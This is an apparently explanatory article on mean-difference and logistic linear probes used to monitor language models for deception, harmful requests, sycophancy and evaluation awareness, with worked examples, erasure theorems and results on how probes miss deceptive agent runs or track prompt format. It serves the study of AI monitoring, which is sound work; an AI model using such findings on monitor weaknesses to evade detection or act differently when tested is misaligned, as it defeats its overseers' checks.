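# Mean-Difference Probes in AI Safety: What They Learn and How to Test It

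## What a probe is and what "only a mean difference" can mean

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is deceptive, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. Many probes in AI safety are linear, meaning they multiply each of the model's internal numbers by a fixed weight and add up the results. The simplest way to get the weights is to average the internal numbers over one set of texts and subtract their average over another. This mean difference includes every average difference the model represents between the two sets. If one set consists of lies and the other of honest answers, it includes whatever the model represents about lying, along with any differences in topic, length or wording. A recurring worry about linear probes is that careful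 training adds little to this subtraction. This worry can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, an activation has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe that reads one token at one layer has 3,584 weights (Wu and Wei, 2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*). Each token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the last token's activation can carry information about the whole text.

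Training a probe requires texts from two classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) builds a deception set from 306 true facts, placing each one in two conversations. The opening instruction describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In both, the assistant's reply is the same fact, cut off five words before its end so that it could still turn out true or false. The probe uses only the activations of the reply, because the opening instruction states the label.

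A reply of seven tokens still produces seven activations, and a simple classifier needs one vector. Three ways of combining them are common:

- Last-token pooling keeps the activation of the final token and drops the rest.
- Mean pooling averages over tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the resulting score as (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation of token j and w the weight vector. Because the score is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same number as scoring the average activation.
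- Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. A trained query vector q gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q · xⱼ), the weights sum to one, and the probe scores the weighted average.

Bajwa and Poesio examined a sycophantic reply in which the assistant repeated a user's false belief. Learned attention put 0.38 of the weight on the token that echoed the wrong answer. An attention probe is linear only in its last step, because the query vector determines how tokens are weighted in the average, or pooled vector, that this step receives. Results about linear probes therefore apply to the pooled vector, not to the probe as a whole.

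### Scores, thresholds and detection rates

A linear probe turns the pooled activation x into a score, w · x + b, where b is a constant. To use the probe as a monitor, a developer picks a threshold and acts on texts that score above it. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the model's normal reply.

Researchers usually compare probes by AUROC, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is inverted. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because the scores of a trained logistic probe centre on zero but raw projections on a mean difference do not, so no single threshold suits both kinds of probe in their study.

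A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positives when few false alarms are allowed. A service that handles mostly harmless traffic can tolerate few false alarms, so the useful measure there is the share of positives the probe catches at a fixed false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports of AI agents that carry out office and shopping tasks. Its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The researchers counted false alarms per turn but detections per run. The benchmark's runs average 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

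The gap also appears outside agent settings. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their best probe caught 43% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses a variant of this measure. It sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts each catches.

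### Two probes and four points

The mean-difference probe uses the weight vector d = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the positive class and μ₀ is that of the negative class. It scores an activation x by the dot product d · x. Papers also call the method difference-in-means, mass-mean, DiffMean or DIM. If a threshold is needed, a common choice is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). The procedure involves no optimization.

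The logistic-regression probe converts the score w · x + b into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts logistic regression, which fits its direction to all the training activations, with the mean difference, which depends only on the two class averages.

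Four invented points show how much the two can differ. The deceptive examples are (2, 0) and (6, 4), and the honest ones are (0, 0) and (4, 4). The deceptive mean is (4, 2) and the honest mean is (2, 2), so d = (2, 0). The score of (6, 4) is 2 × 6 + 0 × 4 = 12. The table gives the other scores and those from a different weight vector, (1, −1).

| Point | Class | Score with d = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
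|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | deceptive | 4 | 2 |
| (6, 4) | deceptive | 12 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | honest | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | honest | 8 | 0 |

Scored with d, the classes average 8 and 4, so the midpoint threshold is 6. The probe misses (2, 0) and raises a false alarm on (4, 4). It ranks three of the four pairs of a deceptive and an honest point correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. The weights (1, −1) separate the classes perfectly, and logistic regression without a penalty converges to that direction on these points. The mean-difference probe gives the second coordinate no weight because its average is the same in both classes, while logistic regression uses it to cancel variation the two coordinates share.

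d can still be useful for changing an activation rather than classifying it. Adding d = (2, 0) to either honest point lands exactly on one of the deceptive points.

### Where the mean difference came from

Linear probes are older than large language models. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them by training linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. Research on truthfulness first used the mean difference for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to give more truthful answers and considered two directions: the weight vector of a trained probe, and the direction from the mean activation of false answers to the mean activation of truthful ones. They called a shift along the second direction "mass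 mean shift" and used it for most of their experiments after it performed best.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, turned the steering vector back into a classifier and named the method mass-mean probing. They were responding to the problem in the four-point example. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated feature and no longer points along truth. Their paper defines two mass-mean probes. One is a plain projection of the centred data onto the mean difference. The other corrects the direction for the covariance of the data, and they use it when test data come from the same distribution as the training data. From here on, "mean-difference probe" always refers to the plain projection.

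A year later, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to harmful and harmless instructions and called the result the refusal direction.

### What safety researchers use probes for

Wu and Wei describe safety probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Probes are attractive because they add little compute to a deployed model, which computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of similar performance.

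Probes are designed to detect different things. Truth probes target whether a statement is true or false, while deception probes target an intent to mislead, which depends on the speaker's situation as much as on the sentence. Other probes target harmful requests, including those hidden in a document that an AI agent reads or in a jailbreak, which is text wrapped around a request to push a model to comply. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber-attack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues describe the work behind them. McKenzie and colleagues use probes to target high-stakes situations, where a conversation could lead to serious harm even if nobody intends it. Sycophancy probes target replies that agree with a user's stated belief when it is false.

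Researchers also build probes for evaluation awareness, meaning internal information that distinguishes a test from real use. These probes often use only the mean difference. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracts the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) does the same in 11 models with 203 pairs of prompts.

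### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a probe "learns only a mean difference" may be making any of these claims:

- (a) If the two classes have the same average activation, a linear probe has nothing to use.
- (b) The trained weight vector is parallel to the mean difference.
- (c) The mean-difference probe detects the property as well as the trained probe does.

The four points satisfy (a), since their class means differ and a linear probe finds something. They violate (b) because d is at 45 degrees to (1, −1), and they violate (c) because d has an AUROC of 0.75, while (1, −1) has an AUROC of 1.

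*LEACE* (2023) proves that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than one that gives every example the same output. This holds for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including the logistic loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still rank examples better than chance when the means are equal, because AUROC measures ranking and not loss. Suppose three positive examples score 1, 1 and −2, and every negative example scores 0. Both averages are zero, yet a random positive outranks a random negative two times in three. Logistic regression trained to its optimum on such data would give every example the same output, for an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data. The theorem rules out little in practice, because two real collections of texts almost never have identical average activations in thousands of dimensions.

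Researchers usually test whether the weights are parallel to the mean difference by computing the cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Both vectors must be in the same coordinates, so researchers who rescale each coordinate before training a logistic probe, as they often do, must undo the rescaling before comparing its weights with d. If the cosine is exactly 1, the two probes rank all examples identically and their AUROCs must agree. A cosine below 1 is a less reliable guide to how similarly the probes perform than it seems. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the plain cosine between two logistic probes, one of them trained on the target dataset, predicts the other's AUROC on that dataset. The cosine explained between 6% and 72% of the variation,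 depending on the model, layer and subject matter. They attribute this to the plain cosine counting every dimension equally, although only dimensions in which the data vary affect the scores. When they weighted the cosine by the covariance of the target data, it explained at least 93% of the variation.

Showing that a mean-difference probe detects as well as a logistic one therefore requires testing both on the same held-out texts, with the same layer and pooling. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) builds a mean-difference probe alongside its logistic one to see whether the signal for true medical answers is there without any fitting. Two probes can reach the same AUROC with different mistakes, so equal AUROC does not show that their vectors are parallel. The result also holds only for the texts tested, and probes with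 equal AUROC can still differ in true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

All three claims could be true of a probe unrelated to its intended concept, because none of them concerns why the two averages differ. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained a logistic probe to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In tests that varied format and context separately, the probe followed the format. It labelled deployment prompts in benchmark format as evaluation and missed evaluation prompts in a casual style. It also classed every prompt from two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests as deployment. Training the weights did not stop the probe from picking up a format difference in the dataset. The four-point arithmetic would also be the same if the first coordinate tracked text length and the "deceptive" examples happened to be longer.

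## Why linear probes depend on class means

A linear probe has nothing to use when the class means are equal (claim (a)). Conversely, if no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, the class means must be equal. *LEACE* gives a short proof of both statements. The proof also explains why, for any two-class property, removing a single direction from the activations leaves every linear probe no better than a constant guess, a result that can be mistaken for a discovery about language models.

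### What the theorem states

The theorem compares probes by their loss, which grows as the scores get worse at predicting the labels. In logistic regression, the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This loss is convex in the score, which means the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are also convex.

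A constant predictor gives every example the same score. When half the examples are positive, the best constant under logistic loss is a probability of 50%, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀, the theorem reads:

*No linear predictor beats the best constant predictor on any convex loss if and only if μ₁ = μ₀.*

The averages can be over a whole population or a finite training set, and the conclusion applies to the loss on whichever one is used.

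### Equal means are sufficient

Take any linear score s(x) = w · x + b.

1. Within each class, the average loss is at least the loss at the class's average score. This is Jensen's inequality, the general form of the convexity property above. For example, two positive examples with scores 3 and −1 have logistic losses of 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. At their average score of 1, the loss is only 0.31.
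2. Because the score is linear, a class's average score is the score of its average activation, w · μ + b.
3. If both classes have the same mean μ, both have the average score w · μ + b. The probe's total loss is then at least the loss of a predictor that gives this one number to every example. That predictor is a constant, so the probe can't beat the best constant.

Step 2 relies on the probe being linear. If the probe squared a coordinate, its average score on a class would depend on the class's spread as well as its mean.

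### Equal means are necessary

Conversely, suppose the class means differ. We need only one convex loss on which some linear probe does better than every constant predictor, and logistic loss works.

Start from the best constant predictor, which has w = 0 and predicts the probability π, the share of positive examples, every time. Let z be the label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. When an example's score rises slightly, its logistic loss changes at the rate π − z, so the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is the average of (π − z)x. This is minus the covariance between the activation and the label. Writing E for an average over all examples:

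E[(π − z)x] = π(πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀) − πμ₁ = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The last factor is the mean difference d. If d is nonzero, the gradient is also nonzero, and a small step from w = 0 along d lowers the loss, so the constant predictor is not optimal.

*LEACE* presents the same calculation in the opposite order and for any number of classes. If a constant prediction is optimal, the gradient is zero, so every coordinate has zero covariance with the label and the class means are equal. The calculation also shows that logistic regression started from zero weights takes its first step along d, though later steps can turn away from d, depending on how the coordinates vary together.

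### Removing one direction

With two classes there is only one mean difference, d, so a single projection equalizes the means. Let u be d divided by its length. Replacing each activation x with x − (x · u)u removes its component along d and leaves the rest unchanged. The new mean difference is d − (d · u)u, which is zero. By the theorem, no linear probe trained on the edited activations can do better than a constant prediction.

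Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, one tracking whether a statement is true and the other how familiar its wording is. Three true and three false statements have these activations:

| Statement | Activation | After removing d |
|---|---|---|
| true | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| true | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| true | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| false | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| false | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
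| false | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Each coordinate alone predicts the label, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the first and 0.83 for the second, counting ties as half. The true statements average (1, 1) and the false ones (0, 0), so d = (1, 1). After projecting out d, both classes average (0, 0). Removing this one direction disables two separate sources of evidence, because only the difference between the coordinates remains, and its average is the same in both classes.

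Projecting out the weight direction of a trained probe usually doesn't have this effect. *Null It Out* (2020) reports that a new classifier can often still recover the label after one classifier's direction is removed. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction.

The earlier four-point example shows why the repetition is necessary. In that example, w = (1, −1) separated the classes perfectly and d = (2, 0) did not. Projecting out w moves the deceptive points to (1, 1) and (5, 5) and the honest ones to (0, 0) and (4, 4), so a new probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.75. Projecting out d leaves both classes with the same two points, (0, 0) and (0, 4), so no classifier can tell them apart. This makes d the better direction to erase even though it is the worse classifier, because removing a direction that separates the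 examples well can still leave differences that other classifiers can use.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for individual words, by trying to remove gender from the vectors of 7,500 masculine and 7,500 feminine words. One projection along the mean difference lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. The single projection also disturbed the vectors less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), it changed 8, while the full INLP procedure changed 43. The paper did not prove that the projection always works in the sense of the theorem, but *LEACE* did a year later.

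With k classes, removing k − 1 directions is enough to equalize the class means. *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions. In comparison, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The eraser that *LEACE* introduces uses correlations between coordinates to restore part of what it deletes. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that equalize the means, including projection along d, it changes the activations least on average. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies with this method lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

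### Does one direction hold all the truth information?

For any two classes in any set of vectors, linear algebra guarantees that there is a single direction whose removal reduces every linear probe for those classes to chance. One-direction erasure therefore does not show that a model keeps all its information about truth in the removed direction, even when every linear probe for true and false statements drops to chance.

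*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results of this kind for answer correctness in five language models. It used RLACE, which learns the direction to remove by training against a linear classifier. Probe AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.94 before the removal, and all five were between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The paper interprets this drop as "confirming necessity" of the subspace it had identified. With INLP on the same models, AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds. Counting truth directions by erasure would therefore give one with RLACE and more than 32 with INLP. Since the models are the same, the difference comes from how each method chooses what to remove. The paper has other evidence that the signal lies in a few dimensions, but the drop to chance adds little to it.

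The same thing happens with random labels. Suppose someone labels 100 texts by coin flip and records an activation of 3,584 numbers for each. The two groups' average activations will differ by chance, and because there are far more dimensions than texts, a linear probe can almost certainly fit the labels perfectly. After the component along d is removed, no linear probe can reach a lower training loss than a constant prediction. This doesn't show that the model stores the coin flips in one direction.

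Successful erasure also does not show that the information was in one place. In the table above, truth and familiarity occupy separate coordinates, and removing the direction (1, 1) stops linear probes from using either. A more informative experiment would compute d on one set of statements and remove it from another with different topics or wording. The theorem does not guarantee erasure on the second set, so a drop to chance there would be evidence that the two sets share a direction.

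### Loss and accuracy can disagree

When two classes have equal means, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction, but a probe can still be more than 50% accurate. Suppose class A has the values −1, −1 and 2 on a single coordinate, and class B has the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, yet a rule that assigns negative values to A and positive values to B gets four of six right.

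The gap can be much larger. If A has 99 values at −1 and one at 99, and B has the same values with the signs reversed, the means are again equal and the same rule is 99% accurate. The extreme value in each class counts as only one mistake when measuring accuracy. A convex loss depends on how wrong the score is, so that mistake raises the loss by at least as much as the other 99 examples lower it.

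Haghighatkhah and colleagues noted that outliers can prevent projection along the mean difference from reducing accuracy. They proposed replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a multidimensional version of the median that a few extreme points can't move far. They proved that this gives nearly the best worst-case guarantee possible for a single projection, but Tukey medians take a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions. The plain mean was enough in their own data, where accuracy fell to 50.6%.

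A probe can also have perfect accuracy when its loss is close to chance. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. The class means must differ in this case, though perhaps only slightly. Without a penalty on the weights, training would enlarge them until the loss fell, but a strong penalty could keep them small. A near-chance loss from a heavily regularized probe is therefore weak evidence that the means are equal.

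Shrinking the component along d isn't enough either. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that if a filter dampens some directions without deleting them, a newly trained linear probe can compensate by changing its weights. If the filter cuts the mean difference to a tenth of its size, weights ten times larger restore the old scores. Only a penalty on large weights or limited numerical precision can limit this compensation.

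Equal means overall can also hide differences within subgroups. Suppose that on some coordinate, true statements about cities average 1 and false ones average 0, while true statements about sums average 0 and false ones average 1. If all four groups are the same size, true and false statements both average 0.5 overall. A single linear probe gains nothing from the coordinate, but separate probes for cities and sums would both work. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for such differences by training a separate probe within each class of the main task. It found that a concept with little linear leakage overall could still leak within those classes.

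### What nonlinear probes and later layers can recover

In the six-statement example, the false statements still lie further from the centre than the true ones after the projection. A rule that labels a statement false when its first coordinate is above 0.75 or below −0.75 gets five of six right. No linear score can express that rule, because the rule treats both ends of the line alike. Real vectors also keep such information. In the word-embedding experiment, a small neural network still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy after the mean projection had reduced the linear classifier to chance accuracy.

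*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to probes that use squares, products and higher powers of the coordinates. A polynomial probe of degree N can't beat a constant prediction on any convex loss if and only if the classes have the same moments up to order N. First-order moments are the means, and second-order moments add the variances and covariances. The proof is almost unchanged, because a polynomial's average depends only on these moments.

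Matching the moments proved harder in practice. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on edited pictures and measured difficulty by the loss that accumulated as the training set grew. For ConvNeXt, a modern image network, equalizing the class means raised this loss only slightly on normalized images, from 5.09 to 5.20. Equalizing the covariances as well lowered it to 1.67, so the classes became far easier to learn. The method transforms each class differently, and the network had learned to recognize the traces these transformations left. *MANCE* (2026) continues the work on nonlinear erasure. It starts from linear erasure and matched covariances, then tests for leakage with a new nonlinear probe. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the data is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

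The guarantee can fail for two linear classifiers in sequence if the first has to pick one of several labels. Ravfogel and colleagues construct four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If opposite quadrants share a class, both classes can have a mean of zero, yet a four-way linear classifier can still identify the quadrant and therefore the class. They tested this on BERT's representations of biographies, after erasing gender until linear classifiers were at most 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. A classifier with four to eight outputs, trained to reveal as much about gender as possible, recovered almost all the gender information.

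The *LEACE* guarantee applies only to the activations at the point of the edit. Later layers are nonlinear and can reconstruct the erased property from what is left. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a number related to an object's spatial extent, for which *LEACE* gives the same guarantee under squared error. A linear probe explained 90% of the number's variation before erasure and essentially none afterwards. After the next attention step, where the model combines information across positions, a new probe explained 91%, almost the same as in the unedited model.

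### The trained weights need not follow d

The gap between the two classes' average scores is w · d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the mean difference. EleutherAI, the research group behind *LEACE*, proved in a blog post that any linear probe that beats a constant prediction must have w · d above zero, for convex losses that never penalize a higher score on a positive example or a lower one on a negative example. The post also proves the converse, that any direction with w · d above zero beats a constant prediction after suitable scaling and shifting. A trained probe's weights still need not be parallel to the mean difference.

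The weights (1, −1) in the four-point example meet this condition, since their dot product with (2, 0) is 2, although they lie 45 degrees away from d. Every direction less than 90 degrees from d also meets it, which is half of all directions in the space. We therefore learn very little about which direction a probe has found from the fact that it beats a constant.

Claim (a) holds for every linear probe on every dataset, whatever the labels mean, so it can't distinguish a concept from a dataset artifact. In the six-statement example, d = (1, 1) mixes truth with familiar wording. If the model represented nothing about truth but the true statements were still worded more familiarly, d would be (0, 1). A linear probe would still do better than a constant prediction, and removing d would still prevent that. Telling these cases apart requires examples where truth and familiar wording don't occur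 together, such as true statements in unfamiliar wording.

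## How covariance and regularization move a trained probe away from the mean difference

The angle between a trained linear probe's weight vector and the mean difference d depends on how the activation coordinates vary together within each class and on how heavily training penalizes large weights. A made-up example with two coordinates shows both effects.

Suppose a truth probe reads two coordinates of an activation. Both rise with the length of a statement, and the first also rises when the statement is true. True and false statements have the same average length, so only the first coordinate differs in mean, and the mean difference is d = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because length moves them together. The within-class covariance matrix S therefore has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it.

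### The direction that separates the classes best

The gap between the two classes' average scores is w · d, and the variance of the scores within a class is w · Sw. A probe separates the classes well when the gap is large compared with this spread. Making w longer increases both in step, so we can fix the gap at w · d = 1 and look for the w with the smallest variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Sw, must lie along d. Otherwise a small change in w could lower the variance and leave the gap alone. So Sw is a multiple of d, and apart from its length,

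w = S⁻¹d

This is the direction of linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. In the example it is proportional to (1, −0.9), which lies 42 degrees from d. The second coordinate tracks length and has the same average in both classes, so subtracting 0.9 times that coordinate from the first removes most of the variation due to length and leaves the gap at 1. The variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.19.

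If each class follows a normal distribution, we can compute the AUROC from these numbers. The score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one has mean w · d and variance 2(w · Sw). The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, or Φ(w · d / √(2 w · Sw)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is 0.76 for d and 0.95 for the discriminant direction.

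The two directions coincide if all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, because S is then a multiple of the identity matrix. They also coincide when coordinates are correlated if d lies along a principal direction of S, one of the perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. For example, with the same S but d = (1, 1), Sd = 1.9d, so S⁻¹d is parallel to d.

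Although logistic regression minimizes a loss rather than the ratio of spread to gap, it also arrives at S⁻¹d when the two classes are normal with the same covariance. In that case, the quadratic terms of the two densities cancel, so the log-odds that an activation x belongs to the positive class are S⁻¹d · x plus a constant, which is the form logistic regression fits. Marks and Tegmark prove this result for unlimited data. They also describe the discriminant as a mean-difference probe in a different space, where the activations have been rescaled to make the within-class covariance the identity matrix. Real activations aren't exactly normal and the two classes can have different covariances, so S⁻¹d only approximates what a logistic probe learns.

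### Weights and mean differences answer different questions

The same equation can be rearranged as Sw = d, so multiplying the discriminant weights by S gives the mean difference. In the example, S times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which is parallel to d.

Neuroscientists use this conversion to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call w a filter and the converted vector a pattern. The filter extracts the label from the data, while the pattern describes how the data change with the label. In their simplest case, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), which cancel the heartbeat, even though the second sensor records none of the brain signal. In another example, the uninformative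 channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, and using both channels raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

They also simulated 64 sensors on which a strong distractor partly overlapped with a weak signal. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalized logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. A penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76, but the weights remained large in a region with no signal. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The plain covariance between each sensor and the label did equally well, and for a two-class label that covariance is proportional to d.

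In the truth example, the length coordinate has a weight of −0.9 even though truth doesn't affect it, so a large weight is poor evidence that a model represents the concept in that coordinate. A coordinate can also be useful for detection when its entry in d is zero.

Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all examples in place of S. This changes only the length of the discriminant vector, because the two matrices differ by a multiple of ddᵀ, which maps every vector to a multiple of d. They also show that w approaches d under a very strong penalty, so the conversion gives a smoothed version of d instead of d itself. With S from the example, Sd = (1, 0.9), which is 42 degrees from d on the opposite side from the discriminant. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the conversion to magnetic brain recordings, interprets only the size of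 each entry, partly because regularization can affect the entry's sign. Anyone who has the labelled activations can avoid the problem by subtracting the class averages directly.

### When logistic regression returns the mean difference

The first gradient step from w = 0 goes along the mean difference d, and later steps turn towards the discriminant. Weights in high-variance directions settle quickly, while those in low-variance directions can keep growing for a long time. Stopping early therefore keeps the probe closer to d.

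A strong penalty also holds the weights near their starting point. Suppose training minimizes the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with no penalty on the constant b. At the optimum the gradients of the two terms cancel, which gives

λw = E[(z − p)x]

Here p is the probability the probe predicts, z is again the label, and E is the average over all examples. As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero and every prediction approaches π, the share of positive examples. The right-hand side then approaches π(1 − π)d, so the direction of w approaches that of d. The probe's ranking of examples depends only on this direction.

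The equation also describes weaker penalties. Because b is free, the errors z − p sum to zero, so the errors on positive examples balance those on negative ones. The vector w is therefore always proportional to a weighted average of the positive activations minus a weighted average of the negative ones, with each example weighted by the size of the probe's error on it. Under a strong penalty, the errors within a class are nearly equal, and the result is the ordinary mean difference. Under a weak penalty, examples that the probe classifies correctly and confidently get little weight, so the harder examples mostly determine the direction.

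*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls a linear classifier "convex" if its weight vector points from a weighted average of one class to a weighted average of the other. The mean-difference classifier is the case where all examples in a class have equal weight. Every penalized logistic probe therefore learns a mean difference in a literal sense, though usually between reweighted classes.

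### The effect of a penalty in each direction

Ridge regression makes the effect of the penalty easy to calculate. It fits the labels by least squares and adds λ times the squared length of w to the total squared error over n examples. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive its weight along each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

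For a two-class label, the covariance between the label and the activations along a principal direction is proportional to the component of the mean difference d along that direction. Ridge regression divides this covariance by the variance along the direction plus λ/n, where λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. With no penalty, this gives the discriminant direction. When λ/n is much larger than every variance, the divisors are nearly the same, so the weights are nearly proportional to d. This limit isn't the direction of greatest variance, because a principal direction that has no covariance with the label gets zero weight at any penalty.

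In the example, the principal directions of S are (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and (1, −1), with variance 0.1. The mean difference (1, 0) contains half of each. Without a penalty their weights are 0.5/1.9 = 0.26 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the low-variance direction dominates. Adding 10 to both variances changes the weights to 0.042 and 0.050. The probe then points along (1, −0.08), about 5 degrees from d, and its AUROC is 0.78. (Using S here instead of the covariance of all examples again changes only the length of w.)

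How strongly a penalty affects the probe in a given direction depends on the variance in that direction. Emneby and colleagues trained ridge probes to predict people's birth years from activations of Llama-2-7B. Based on its effect on the model's output, they chose a penalty of λ = 10,000 for 8,000 prompts, so λ/n was 1.25. The largest principal direction had a variance of 25,570, so adding 1.25 makes almost no difference. In a direction with variance 0.01, the same penalty makes the weight 126 times smaller. One penalty can therefore leave the probe close to the discriminant in some directions and close to d in others. To make the whole vector nearly parallel to d, λ/n must exceed the variance of every direction in which d has a sizeable component.

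### Standardizing the coordinates first

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation sᵢ before training changes the strong-penalty limit. In the rescaled coordinates the mean difference is dᵢ/sᵢ, and a strong penalty makes the weights proportional to it. Undoing the rescaling divides each weight by sᵢ again, so the limit in the original coordinates is

wᵢ ∝ dᵢ / sᵢ²

If d = (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the rescaling gives (1, 0.01), which is 44 degrees from d. A low cosine between d and a probe trained on standardized data with a heavy penalty therefore doesn't show that the probe uses correlations between coordinates, because the rescaling alone can produce the angle.

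The limit differs slightly from the discriminant with all correlations set to zero, because sᵢ usually includes the variation between the classes as well as within them. To measure what the correlations contribute, we can shuffle each coordinate separately among the examples of each class. This keeps the class means and variances the same but removes the correlations, apart from chance. In the running example, a discriminant probe trained on the shuffled data would be d, so any difference from the probe trained on the original data would be due to the correlation.

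### Too few examples in thousands of dimensions

So far we have treated S as known, but in practice researchers estimate it from the training examples, often with fewer examples than dimensions. In the earlier example of 100 texts with coin-flip labels and activations of 3,584 numbers, the estimated within-class covariance has zero variance in at least 3,486 directions. It therefore has no inverse, and S⁻¹d cannot be computed. The mean difference almost certainly has a component in these zero-variance directions. A probe that uses only this component gives all training examples in a class the same score and gives the two classes different scores, so it can fit even random labels perfectly.

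Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution on such data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that the loss can always fall further towards zero as the weights grow. According to *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020), the direction of the weights still converges under gradient descent to that of the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. The examples nearest the boundary determine this separator, whereas every example contributes equally to d.

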